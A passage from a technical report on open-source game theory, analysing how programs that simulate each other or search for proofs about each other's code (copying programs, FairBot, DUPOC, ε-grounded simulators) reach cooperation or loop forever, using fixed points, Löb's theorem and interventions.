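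No program in this trace ever received an answer from another. The D came from the default line in the outermost program, and with C in that line the outcome would have been (C, C). The other settings show how little the copying instruction contributes:

| A's step limit and default | B's step limit and default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, D | 1,000 steps, D | (D, D) |
| 1,000 steps, C | 1,000 steps, C | (C, C) |
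| 1,000 steps, C | 1,000 steps, D | (C, D) |
| 1,000 steps, C | 10 steps, D | (D, D) |

In the third row the programs return different actions although both are supposed to copy, so the outcome isn't a solution of x = y and y = x. In the fourth row B stops after simulating 10 steps of A, which takes B about 100 steps. That is well within A's limit, so A receives B's default and copies it, and B's much shorter limit determines the action of both programs.

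A programmer might shrink the time limit at each level, so that the innermost run times out first and its default passes up through the others. This amounts to adding a base case, so the approximants start from D instead of ⊥. For copying programs, applying F to D any number of times gives D. For a program that returns the opposite of its copy's answer, the results alternate between D and C, so the outcome depends on whether the number of levels is even or odd.

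Timing is not extensional, since a timed program can treat an opponent that cooperates after 900 steps differently from one that cooperates after 1,100. Such a program can therefore break monotonicity without contradicting the Myhill–Shepherdson theorem, for example by returning D when its simulation never finishes and C when the simulation quickly returns C.

If the default is D, two copies of the program defect and earn 1 each, as they would without simulating. If the default is C, two copies earn 3 each, but an opponent can exploit the program by idling until the time limit has passed and then defecting, which earns the opponent 4 and the program 0. The other known way to cut off a chain of simulations is to let each run stop with a small random probability, which does not use a clock.

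### Proving what the opponent returns

The remaining option is to reason about code without running it. Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it and defects otherwise. Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express claims about programs and proofs because one can encode both as numbers. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

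FairBot cooperates with its copy. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The two programs appear to face the same regress as the copying program, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what a version with a very large limit on proof length would do against its copy. At first, all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

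□P means "there is a proof of P in Peano Arithmetic". Löb's theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P. Although □P → P merely expresses confidence in Peano Arithmetic's own proofs, Peano Arithmetic can prove it only for statements P that it can prove anyway. For example, if it could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in Peano Arithmetic, then the Riemann hypothesis is true", it could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

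The proof uses three facts about Peano Arithmetic. If it proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement has a proof. It can prove that □X implies □□X. It can also prove that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then so does Y. Now suppose it proves □P → P.

1. By a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves, there is a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "□S → P". Informally, S is the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then P".
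2. Suppose S has a proof. Then "□S → P" has one too. Since S has a proof, □S also has a proof. Combining these gives a proof of P. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
3. By assumption it proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so it has now proved S. It therefore proves □S, and by step 3 it proves P.

For two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the programs' code, Peano Arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so Peano Arithmetic also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, it then proves "A and B". Each FairBot's condition is met, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues treat the two programs as separate implementations to make clear that the argument doesn't require identical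 source code. The programs may differ in programming language and even, to some extent, in proof system.

### Searching for a proof without a limit

FairBot as defined cannot be run, because it defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and no finite search can establish that in every case. One way to make it runnable is to remove the default of defecting. The resulting program goes through all finite strings in order of length, returns C if it finds such a proof, and never returns D.

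The program halts against its copy. Any proof that the copy cooperates is at some finite position in the list, so the search would reach it. Peano Arithmetic can prove this from the code, so it again proves □B → A and □A → B and, by Löb's theorem, both A and B. The search therefore finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the program returns C.

The proof-searching program runs forever against an opponent that always defects. "The opponent cooperates" is false, so it has no proof, and the search never ends. The player's payoff then depends on the game's rule for programs that do not halt. There is a short proof that the opponent defects, so adding a second search that returns D on finding such a proof would fix this case. However, the argument that copies cooperate with each other would no longer work unchanged, because a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation only if no proof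 of defection came earlier in the list.

Comparing this searcher with a slightly altered copying program shows the contrast with simulation most clearly. The altered program returns C if its simulation returns C and loops forever if its simulation returns D. Its function is F(C) = C, F(D) = ⊥ and F(⊥) = ⊥, and the searcher has the same function. If the opponent returns C, a record of its run proves that it does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about simulation in general. If the opponent returns D or never returns, the claim that it cooperates is false and has no proof.

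So the searcher is extensional, and a pair of searchers satisfies the same equations as a pair of altered copying programs, x = F(y) and y = F(x). These equations have two solutions, (⊥, ⊥) and (C, C). The simulators run forever, which is the least solution, (⊥, ⊥), while the searchers return (C, C). Here too, a program that inspects code can reach a solution that a pure simulator can't.

The two derivations differ in one step. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. For the simulators, the code implies that each program returns C if its opponent does. This amounts to P → P, which is true of any statement and so proves nothing about P. For the searchers, the code implies □P → P, the premise of Löb's theorem. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove □P → P for the simulators, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove P, which is false since the simulators never return.

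Odifreddi's induction works because a pure simulator can learn what its copy does only from a finished run of that copy, which must be shorter than its own run. A proof searcher also accepts proofs that contain no run of its copy. If it accepted only records of complete runs, it would never halt either, because the record of each program's search would have to contain a record of the other's, and finite records cannot be nested this way without end. Löb's argument avoids the nesting by drawing a conclusion from the existence of a proof without writing that proof out.

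One searcher in the loop is enough for both programs to halt. Suppose a searcher plays the ordinary copying program, and let Q be the statement that the copying program cooperates. If Q has a proof, the searcher finds it and returns C, so the copying program, which runs the searcher, also returns C. This argument can be formalized in Peano Arithmetic, which therefore proves □Q → Q and, by Löb's theorem, Q. The searcher then halts with C, so the copying program's simulation of it finishes.

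The logical equations also have unique solutions, up to provable equivalence, if they meet a condition from provability logic. Barasz and colleagues use the theorem that when a statement is equivalent to a formula in which it occurs only inside a □, any two solutions are provably equivalent. So p ↔ □p has only one solution, that p is true, while the equation between answers x = x has three, C, D and ⊥.

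### Searching up to a limit, with a default

The other way to make FairBot runnable is to restrict the search to proofs of at most k characters and defect if it finds none. This program halts against every opponent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

Löb's original theorem does not cover DUPOC, because a proof might exist but be longer than the program's limit. Critch proved a version for bounded proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For DUPOC, p(k) is the statement that the program with limit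 k cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k itself. The limit eventually exceeds the length of the proof because one fixed argument handles all large values of k. Applying that argument to a particular k adds little more than the length of k written out, which grows only with its number of digits.

So for large k, two copies of DUPOC cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the program would defect. Most reasoned that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof that the other program finds a proof, and so on without end.

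The mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. For large k, two copies of it find that proof and defect, even though CUPOD looks like the friendlier program. In both cases the outcome is the opposite of the default, whereas two copying programs with equal time limits always end at their default.

In a sound proof system, a proof search fails if finding the proof would make the proved statement false. Suppose a program searches up to a fixed limit for a proof that its opponent cooperates, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. If it found such a proof against an exact copy of itself, both programs would defect, so the proved statement would be false. No such proof exists, so both searches reach the limit and both programs cooperate. The corresponding simulator, whose defining equation is x = not x, never halts.

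Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping C and D turns one program into the other, which suggests that they must choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, only that outcome would remain. However, the proof checker inside the programs need not treat the two letters symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by fixing a particular proof system, in which the symbols for the two actions stand for 0 and 1 in an unspecified order. Exchanging the symbols turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two searches succeed or fail together. Their result, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, holds for their system at every limit k. The general conjecture remains open for systems without this symmetry.

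A limit on proof length also gives up extensionality, because an opponent that certainly cooperates gets the default action if its code makes this hard to prove. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD playing against a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD can't write down a proof that the opponent defects, so it cooperates and earns 0. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. A failed search is also weak evidence for any third party since, as Duclaux and colleagues explain, the absence of a proof within k characters doesn't prove a statement false. There may also be no proof within k characters that the search fails, which makes an action taken by default hard for other programs to predict.

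FairBot and DUPOC also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when defecting would earn 4. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot must look for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic itself cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. With the stronger system, PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

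The biggest drawback is computing time. Searching strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, so a limit high enough for Löb's argument may be far beyond any computer. Critch and colleagues reply that the argument doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. But someone would have to write that proof for those particular programs beforehand, and the more closely a search is fitted to one implementation, the less variation it tolerates in the opponent's code. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that two copies of DUPOC with a practical search method could halt and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, but listed the question as an open problem.

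## Self-simulation with a random chance of stopping

A program can also avoid an endless chain of simulations, without a clock or a proof, by randomly answering some of the time without running its opponent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, lists such programs as a third family alongside text comparison and proof search, and reports that their proponents find simulation more robust and "less mind-bending" than Löb's theorem.

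A program that draws random numbers may return C on one run, D on the next and nothing on a third, so C, D and ⊥ are no longer enough to describe its result.

### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

The pair (c, d) describes such a program, where c is the probability that it returns C and d is the probability that it returns D. This pair is a subprobability distribution, meaning that c + d can be less than 1. The remainder, 1 − c − d, is the probability that the program never halts. The pair (1, 0) describes a program that always returns C, and (0.5, 0.3) describes one that runs forever a fifth of the time. A program that never halts has the pair (0, 0), which replaces ⊥.

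In the information order, (c, d) ⊑ (c′, d′) if c ≤ c′ and d ≤ d′. Going up the order moves probability from running forever to C or D, but never between C and D, so (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are not comparable. The limit of a rising sequence is the pair of limits of c and d.

Unlike in a flat domain, a sequence can keep rising towards a limit without ever reaching it. A program also no longer has to ignore its simulation to answer. If F(⊥) = (0.01, 0), monotonicity requires only that the program return C at least 1% of the time, whatever the simulation does, and its behavior the other 99% of the time can depend on the simulation.

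Kleene's fixed-point theorem still applies if F is continuous. F is continuous for a program that stops with a fixed probability and otherwise combines finitely many simulated answers, because the formula for F only adds and multiplies nonnegative numbers. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) states the theorem in the same form as a basis for reasoning about loops.

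The least solution also matches what a machine does. *On the Termination Problem for Probabilistic Higher-Order Recursive Programs* (Kobayashi, Dal Lago and Grellois, 2018) defines a program's halting probability as the sum of the probabilities of all its finite runs, then characterises this sum as the least solution of fixed-point equations.

The limit of the approximants can be less than the true halting probability if a program may also choose among infinitely many options that have no probabilities attached. For example, if an adversary picks any whole number and the program counts down from it to 0, the program always halts. But whatever the cutoff, the adversary can pick a larger number, so every approximant gives a worst-case halting probability of 0, and so does their limit. Applying F to the limit gives the correct value of 1. *Countable Nondeterminism in Weighted Programming* (2026)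 works through a loop with infinitely many such options that halts with probability 1, although the limit of its approximants is only 1/2. The programs below make no such choices.

### The ε-grounded copying program

Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise behaves like the copying program. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

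Suppose the program plays a copy of itself, and the simulated copy returns C with probability c and D with probability d. Then the program returns C with probability ε + (1 − ε)c and D with probability (1 − ε)d. The approximants start from (0, 0), so d stays at 0, since no run ever has a D to copy. Writing p for the probability of C leaves one equation:

p = ε + (1 − ε)p

If ε is above 0, the only solution is p = 1. The approximants are 0, ε, ε + (1 − ε)ε and so on. After n levels the value is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the probability that at least one of n draws stops a program. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.01 after one level, about 0.634 after 100 and about 0.993 after 500. These values never reach 1, but their limit is 1. An endless run is still possible, because every draw might let the simulation continue, but its probability is 0.

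The number of nested simulations is k with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, with an average of (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 for ε = 0.01. A computer with room for 1,375 levels would run out of space about once in a million games. In the AXRP interview, Filan calls the long back-and-forth "a little bit wasteful", since two proof searchers need only the time for one argument, however cautious they are. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests a compiler that recognises the pattern. The compiled program could draw the depth directly, take the C from the deepest level and apply "copy" that many times, without making the calls. This would bring back some reading of code, but only to save time.

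The program is also hard to exploit. An opponent that always defects earns 4 when the program cooperates blindly and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. Cooperating earns 3, so defecting is better only if ε is above 2/3, the bound Oesterheld gives for two such programs to be in equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, the defector averages 1.03 and the program 0.99. By contrast, an opponent that stalls can always limit a timed copier with a default of C to a payoff of 0. The random draw does not help against an opponent that never returns anything. The program's pair is then (0.01, 0), and it fails to halt 99% of the time.

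### The jump at ε = 0

At ε = 0 the program is the plain copying program, and its equation becomes p = p. Every number from 0 to 1 solves this equation, so the least solution is 0. For every positive ε the least solution is 1, so it stays at 1 as ε approaches 0 and jumps to 0 at ε = 0.

The jump comes from allowing unlimited depth. For any fixed number of levels n, the approximant 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ changes smoothly with ε and approaches 0 as ε does. With 1,000 levels, the chance of an answer is 0.99996 for ε = 0.01, 0.63 for ε = 0.001 and 0.01 for ε = 0.00001. On a real computer, the program would therefore run out of memory more and more often as ε shrinks, with no jump.

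The limit for ε-grounded programs as ε shrinks to 0 depends on what the program does when it stops early. If it cooperates with probability w in that case, the equation is p = εw + (1 − ε)p, and the solution is p = w for every positive ε. A programmer can therefore obtain any probability of cooperation by choosing w, and two copies always defect if w = 0. The equation for two plain copying programs, p = p, contains no such choice, so the limit doesn't show that they cooperate.

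The same thing happens with the program that returns the opposite of its copy's answer. Suppose it cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise reverses the simulated answer. Its probabilities of cooperating and defecting then satisfy c = ε + (1 − ε)d and d = (1 − ε)c, so c = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.01, the program cooperates 50.25% of the time and defects 49.75% of the time. As ε shrinks, both probabilities approach 1/2. At ε = 0, both equations reduce to c = d, which holds for every pair from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the least solution is again (0, 0).

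### Three players who each simulate the other two

A natural extension to three players is to cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise to run both other programs and cooperate only if both do. The random draw then no longer ensures halting.

Let h be the probability that a run halts when all three players use this program. A run halts if its draw tells it to stop, or if both of its simulations halt. It can't finish early by receiving a D, because every answer in the chain comes from a program that stopped and cooperated. If each simulation makes its own independent draws, both halt with probability h², so

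h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1 these are 1 and 1/9. The approximants settle on 1/9:

| Levels allowed | Two players, ε = 0.1 | Three players, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 0.1900 | 0.1090 |
| 3 | 0.2710 | 0.1107 |
| 5 | 0.4095 | 0.1111 |
| 10 | 0.6513 | 0.1111 |
| 50 | 0.9948 | 0.1111 |

So h = 1 satisfies the equation but is not the machine's halting probability, since the machine runs forever with probability 8/9. The game needs a move from each player, and if the referee's three runs are independent, they all halt with probability only 1/729.

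Cooper and colleagues prove by induction that no approximant exceeds ε/(1 − ε). The first approximant, ε, is below that value. If one approximant is at most ε/(1 − ε), the next is at most ε + (1 − ε)(ε/(1 − ε))², which simplifies to ε/(1 − ε). When ε is at least 1/2, this bound is at least 1, so 1 is the least solution and the programs halt with probability 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues study the same equation for a function that either stops or calls itself on the result of another call to itself, and they interpret it as a random walk. In the game, the walk tracks the count of runs that have yet to make their draw, which starts at 1. Each draw lowers the count by one with probability ε and otherwise raises it by one, because two new simulations replace the run that started them. The computation ends if the count reaches 0. With ε = 0.1, the count rises nine times out of ten, so it usually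 drifts upward and never reaches 0.

Running a program is enough to confirm that its halting probability is above 0.11, by adding up the probabilities of different finite runs until the total exceeds 0.11. Proving that the probability is exactly 1 is harder. Kobayashi and colleagues show that no method can decide this for all programs in their language whose functions take other functions as inputs.

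### Why the larger solution can be false

Vieira (2023), in *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, finds the same problem in dynamic programs, which solve large problems by combining stored answers to smaller ones. Vieira defines an item's value as a sum over all the finite ways of deriving it. These values satisfy a set of equations, but circular equations may have other solutions too. For example, x = c + x² has two solutions when c is between 0 and 1/4, and only the smaller equals the sum over derivations.

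The three-player equation is a case of this one. Multiplying it by 1 − ε and writing x for (1 − ε)h gives x = ε(1 − ε) + x². In both settings the approximants add up the probabilities of finite computations, by the height of the derivation or by the depth of the simulations, so the larger solution includes probability that doesn't come from any finite computation.

Picking the smaller number is not always right, however. Vieira's other example is x = 1 + ax, which encodes the sum 1 + a + a² + …. Algebra gives x = 1/(1 − a), which is −1 when a = 2, but the sum is infinite. The same error can arise when counting simulations. Let N be the average number of runs that one run gives rise to, including itself. For three players, N = 1 + 2(1 − ε)N, and with ε = 0.1 algebra gives N = −1.25. The true average is infinite, because the expected number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.8 at each level.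 Restricting the domain to nonnegative numbers and infinity removes the error. Infinity is then the only solution for three players. For two players the equation is N = 1 + 0.9N, which has solutions 10 and infinity, and the least solution, 10, is correct.

A solution that may be too large is still useful as an upper bound. *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (2026) uses this for loops with random choices. The average number of visits to each state is the least solution of an equation, so any solution with a finite total proves that the loop's expected running time is finite. Finding N = 10 by algebra therefore shows that the two-player simulation has a finite expected length, but finding h = 1 the same way proves nothing about halting, because the true probability may be lower.

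### Simulating only one opponent

Cooper and colleagues show that the halting probability is below 1 whenever a run starts more than one simulation on average and the simulations make independent draws. The obvious remedy is to simulate one randomly chosen opponent, which brings back the equation h = ε + (1 − ε)h.

This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1, while a defector keeps 2 for itself instead. Each program copies whichever opponent it simulates. If one player defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The defector gains 1 each time it defects and loses 1 for each other player that defects, so defecting does not benefit it if ε is at most 1/3.

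The remedy fails when players have to punish a particular culprit. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 can cooperate or defect, and player 1 can punish only by moving 3 units from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may be retaliating against player 3. To tell which, player 1 needs to simulate both of them and see what happened before the defection.

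### One random sequence for every simulation

Cooper and colleagues make this possible by controlling the random numbers that the simulations receive. They treat a program as deterministic, with an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, so a program that runs another can choose which list to pass to it.

In the simplest version, a program looks at the first number on its list. If that number is below ε, it answers at once. Otherwise, it deletes the number and passes the rest of the list to every simulation it starts. All the simulations then read the same numbers and stop at the same point, so two simulations both halt with probability h instead of h². The halting equation is again h = ε + (1 − ε)h, and its only solution is 1.

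The full version can also look further back. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04.

1. The program finds the first number below 0.1. Three numbers come before it, so the program places itself at time step 3.
2. It runs every player's program, including its own, on the list that starts at 0.04. Those runs are at time step 0 and answer without simulating anything.
3. It runs all the programs again on the list that starts at 0.81, which puts them at time step 1, and then on the list that starts at 0.35, which puts them at time step 2.
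4. It now has a record of three rounds of play. It feeds this record to a policy, which returns an action.

The record resembles the history of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and the real move corresponds to the last round. A simulated program can't determine how many time steps come after its own, so it can't determine that it is simulated.

Cooper and colleagues prove that any number of these programs halt against each other with probability 1, provided each has an ε above 0. The values of ε may differ, because every program stops, at the latest, at the first number below the smallest ε. The result also holds if one player submits a different program that meets certain conditions. It must never run itself against the other submitted programs. When it runs those programs, it must pass on its own list with at most some fixed quantity of numbers removed from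 the front. It must start only finitely many such runs and halt whenever they do. It also must not search for a list that has probability 0, such as one with no number below ε.

The programs halt with probability 1, but they can be slow. With three players, a program at time step T sets off 4ᵀ runs, counting itself. At ε = 0.1 the average time step is 9, and a program at that step sets off 262,144 runs. Cooper and colleagues show that the expected running time is infinite if at least two players have an ε below 1/2. But most of these runs are duplicates, since there are only three different ones at each time step, or 27 in all for a program at time step 9. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε, as long as the policies themselves run in polynomial time.

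### What a shared list adds

The players don't need a common source of randomness for their programs to halt. Cooper and colleagues prove the same halting result when each player has a private list of random numbers and passes it down to everything its program simulates. A common source does affect which outcomes the programs can support.

If all players' programs receive the same list, simulation can support every payoff that the players could reach by coordinated play and that gives each of them strictly more than the others could hold them to. But programs may also have private random numbers, which could make a simulated move differ from the real one. No general method can decide whether a program's answer depends on these numbers, so the simulator checks only whether the program reads them. If it does, the record shows a special symbol instead of its move, and the policies can punish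 the program.

Cooperation can fail with private lists alone. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. The first two to defect, in numerical order, get 14 each, and the rest get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but it takes two lawyers to enforce a fair split, which leaves each pirate with 9.

Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever the number after the stopping number on its list is below 3/4. All the simulations that another pirate runs from a given list use the same number, so that pirate sees pirate 1 defect either every time or never. Each of the other two pirates sees a defection with probability 3/4, independently of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 really does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, they often fail to do so together, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages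 about 10.66. Both averages are above 10, so pirate 1 gains by defecting. With a common list, the other two pirates would see the same defections and hire their lawyers together.

Cooper and colleagues show that this obstacle applies to all programs that use the others only by simulating them. Without a common list, such programs cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates if stalling is not allowed as a punishment. Private lists are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because it then doesn't matter whether punishments coincide. The game in which player 1 moves units between the other two is one of these, so the programs can support full cooperation in it.

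The players could build a common list themselves. Each would include a random string in its program, and the programs would combine the strings into a seed for a random number generator. No player could bias the result if the others chose their strings at random. But a finite seed sets a maximum time step, and a program that could detect that it was at the maximum could safely defect, because it could not be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this too hard to exploit, but leave the question to future work.

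In the AXRP interview, Filan also worries that everyone has to agree on the same scheme of time steps. Oesterheld accepts this as a drawback that the original ε-grounded program does not have. If players choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the interaction no longer corresponds to a repeated game, and their behavior is harder to predict.

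## What happens when one equation in the loop is overridden

The least solutions described so far are for programs as written. A decision counterfactual concerns the system after an intervention do(x = a), which replaces the equation for x with x = a. Any loops among the other equations remain, so the altered system also needs a solution.

### The altered system still has a least solution

Take a system with n unknowns, x₁ to xₙ, in which each equation gives one unknown as a monotone function of all of them. The intervention do(x₁ = C) replaces the first function with one that always returns C. This function is monotone because its output never changes, so every function in the altered system is monotone, and Kleene's theorem gives the system a least solution. The same holds for do(x₁ = D), for do(x₁ = ⊥), and for overriding several unknowns at once.

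If each of the n unknowns can only be C, D or ⊥, the approximants reach this solution by round n, because every unknown starts as ⊥ and can change at most once.

Equations that range only over definite values are not guaranteed to have a solution after one of them is overridden. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, study systems of causal equations that have random inputs and may form cycles. An intervention can remove a system's only solution or give a solution to a system that had none. Bongers and colleagues therefore define a model by its equations alone and treat its solutions separately, so that an intervention always yields a model, even one with no solution.

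Other researchers exclude the difficult cases. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, define interventions for ProbLog, a language of logical rules and facts that hold with given probabilities. To override a statement, they delete every rule that concludes it and, if the new value is "true", add the statement as a fact. They require exactly one solution under every possible intervention, which is guaranteed if no statement depends on itself. The rule "p if p" fails this requirement, since p can be true or false. (Logic programming normally makes p false here, because it treats whatever the rules don't derive as false.)

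### An override can end a loop or start one

For two copying programs, the equations are x = y and y = x, and the least solution is (⊥, ⊥). Under do(x = C) they become x = C and y = x. The approximants are (⊥, ⊥), (C, ⊥) and (C, C), so both programs cooperate. Under do(x = D) both defect. B's code is the same with or without the override, but the overridden A returns at once instead of starting another run of B.

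This result requires the override to reach every run of A, including the one inside B. Suppose it changes only m, the move that the referee records for player 1, and the equations are m = x, x = y and y = x. Then do(m = C) leaves x and y undefined. Player 1 has a move, but B's simulation of A never halts. Causal decision theory would use this override.

In the opposite case, a program that halts as written stops halting under an override. Let A always cooperate, and let B follow two instructions:

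- Run A. If it cooperates, return C.
- If it defects, run a copy of this program on A and return the copy's answer.

As written, A and B both return C, and B never reaches its second instruction. Under do(x = D), B reads D and runs a copy of itself, which also reads D and runs another copy. B's equation becomes y = y, whose least solution is ⊥. Running the original pair never reveals this loop, because it lies in the branch for an action that A never takes.

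| System | As written | do(x = C) | do(x = D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copies B, B copies A | (⊥, ⊥) | (C, C) | (D, D) |
| A copies B, B reverses A | (⊥, ⊥) | (C, D) | (D, C) |
| A cooperates, B simulates itself if A defects | (C, C) | (C, C) | (D, ⊥) |

The system in the second row has no solution among C and D, but gains one under either override. An override can also remove a solution. If we change B in the third row to return the opposite of its copy's answer, the system has the solution (C, C) without an override, but under do(x = D) B's equation becomes y = not y, which neither C nor D satisfies. With ⊥ available, the least solution under do(x = D) is still (D, ⊥).

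### What an override cannot change

In the table, an override removes a definite answer only where it contradicts what A does as written. The following derivation, made for this report rather than taken from a published paper, explains why, using only monotonicity and the approximants.

Let p be the least solution of the original system and q the least solution after do(x₁ = a). If p₁, the original value of x₁, satisfies p₁ ⊑ a, then p ⊑ q. When the possible values are C, D and ⊥, this condition holds exactly when x₁ was undefined or already had the value a.

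1. Both sequences of approximants start with every unknown undefined.
2. Suppose that at some round the original approximant lies below the overridden one. Every unknown other than x₁ has the same monotone function in both systems, so its next value in the original system also lies below its next value in the overridden system.
3. The value of x₁ in the original sequence never rises above p₁, so it always lies below a. In the overridden sequence, x₁ equals a from the first round on.
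4. The original approximant therefore lies below the overridden one at every round, and the same is true of their limits, so p ⊑ q.

If a = p₁, the override does not change the least solution. The original solution p satisfies the altered system, because its first component is p₁ and the other equations are the same. Since q is the least solution of that system, q ⊑ p. Together with p ⊑ q, this gives p = q.

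Overriding an undefined variable may supply answers to programs that were waiting for it, but it can't change or remove an answer that a program already gives. So if a predictor returns "one box" even though the agent's program runs forever, it returns "one box" under every override of the agent's action. This may not hold for a predictor with a time limit, because its answer need not be a monotone function of the agent's answer.

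The argument also covers programs that draw random numbers, but there the condition p₁ ⊑ a is harder to meet. In the game where three players each simulate the other two, with ε = 0.1 and independent draws, each program has the pair (1/9, 0) without an override. The override do(x = C) gives the first program the pair (1, 0), which lies above (1/9, 0). The other two programs' probabilities of cooperating, y and z, then satisfy y = 0.1 + 0.9z and z = 0.1 + 0.9y. The only solution is y = z = 1, so both programs halt with probability 1.

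The override do(x = D) also makes the other two programs halt with probability 1, since each now needs only one simulation that can run for a long time. But (0, 1) does not lie above (1/9, 0), so the guarantee no longer applies. Each of the two programs now cooperates only when its own draw makes it do so, with probability 0.1, slightly less than the original 1/9.

### Conditionals about a running program

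One can evaluate a counterfactual by solving altered equations or by altering a program and running it. Ibeling and Icard worked out the logic of the second approach in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (2018). Each of their models consists of a Turing machine and a tape whose squares are variables with the value 0 or 1. The machine changes these values as it runs.

An intervention α is a finite list of variables with a value for each. The altered machine first writes those values on the tape. It then runs as usual but ignores every instruction to write to a square that holds a listed variable, so the values stay fixed for the whole run. The conditional [α]β, roughly "if α were true, β would be true", holds if β is true of the tape at the end of every halting run of the altered machine. The definition covers every halting run because Ibeling and Icard allow machines that may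 choose between several next steps. A deterministic machine has at most one halting run.

If the altered machine never halts, it has no halting runs, so [α]β is true for any β, just as "every unicorn is white" is true if there are no unicorns. One example is a machine that halts once it has both players' answers, where program B simulates itself when A defects. Under do(x = D) this machine never halts, so "if A defected, B would cooperate", "if A defected, B would defect" and even "if A defected, B would both cooperate and not cooperate" are all true. An agent that chose actions by looking for true conditionals of this kind could make very bad choices.

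Ibeling and Icard also define a dual, ⟨α⟩β, as the denial of [α](not β). It is true if at least one halting run ends with β true, so a machine that never halts makes it false. For a deterministic machine there are three cases:

| The run under α | [α]β | [α](not β) | ⟨α⟩β | ⟨α⟩(not β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts with β true | true | false | true | false |
| Halts with β false | false | true | false | true |
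| Never halts | true | true | false | false |

Computer scientists draw the same distinction between partial correctness, where a program gives the right result if it stops, and total correctness, where it also stops. In terms of least solutions, ⟨α⟩β holds when the solution is a definite value that satisfies β, while [α]β also holds when the solution is ⊥.

Some laws hold for every machine. One is [α]α, since whatever the intervention fixes is still in place at the end. Another is that [α](β → γ) and [α]β together imply [α]γ. A machine that never halts satisfies both, because every conditional of the form [α]β is true of it.

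Two further axioms hold only for restricted classes of machines. Axiom F, ⟨α⟩β → [α]β, holds for deterministic machines, because what is true of the only halting run is true of every halting run. Axiom D, [α]β → ⟨α⟩β, holds for machines that halt on every tape and under every intervention. The last row of the table violates it. Axiom D also rules out contradictory conditionals. If [α]β and [α](not β) were both true, D would give ⟨α⟩β, which by definition means that [α](not β) is false.

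Ibeling and Icard prove that the basic laws, with F, D, both or neither, yield exactly the formulas valid for the corresponding class of machines. With neither axiom, that class contains all machines. A logic for programs that may loop must therefore omit D, the axiom that excludes contradictions.

### No general method tells which conditionals hold

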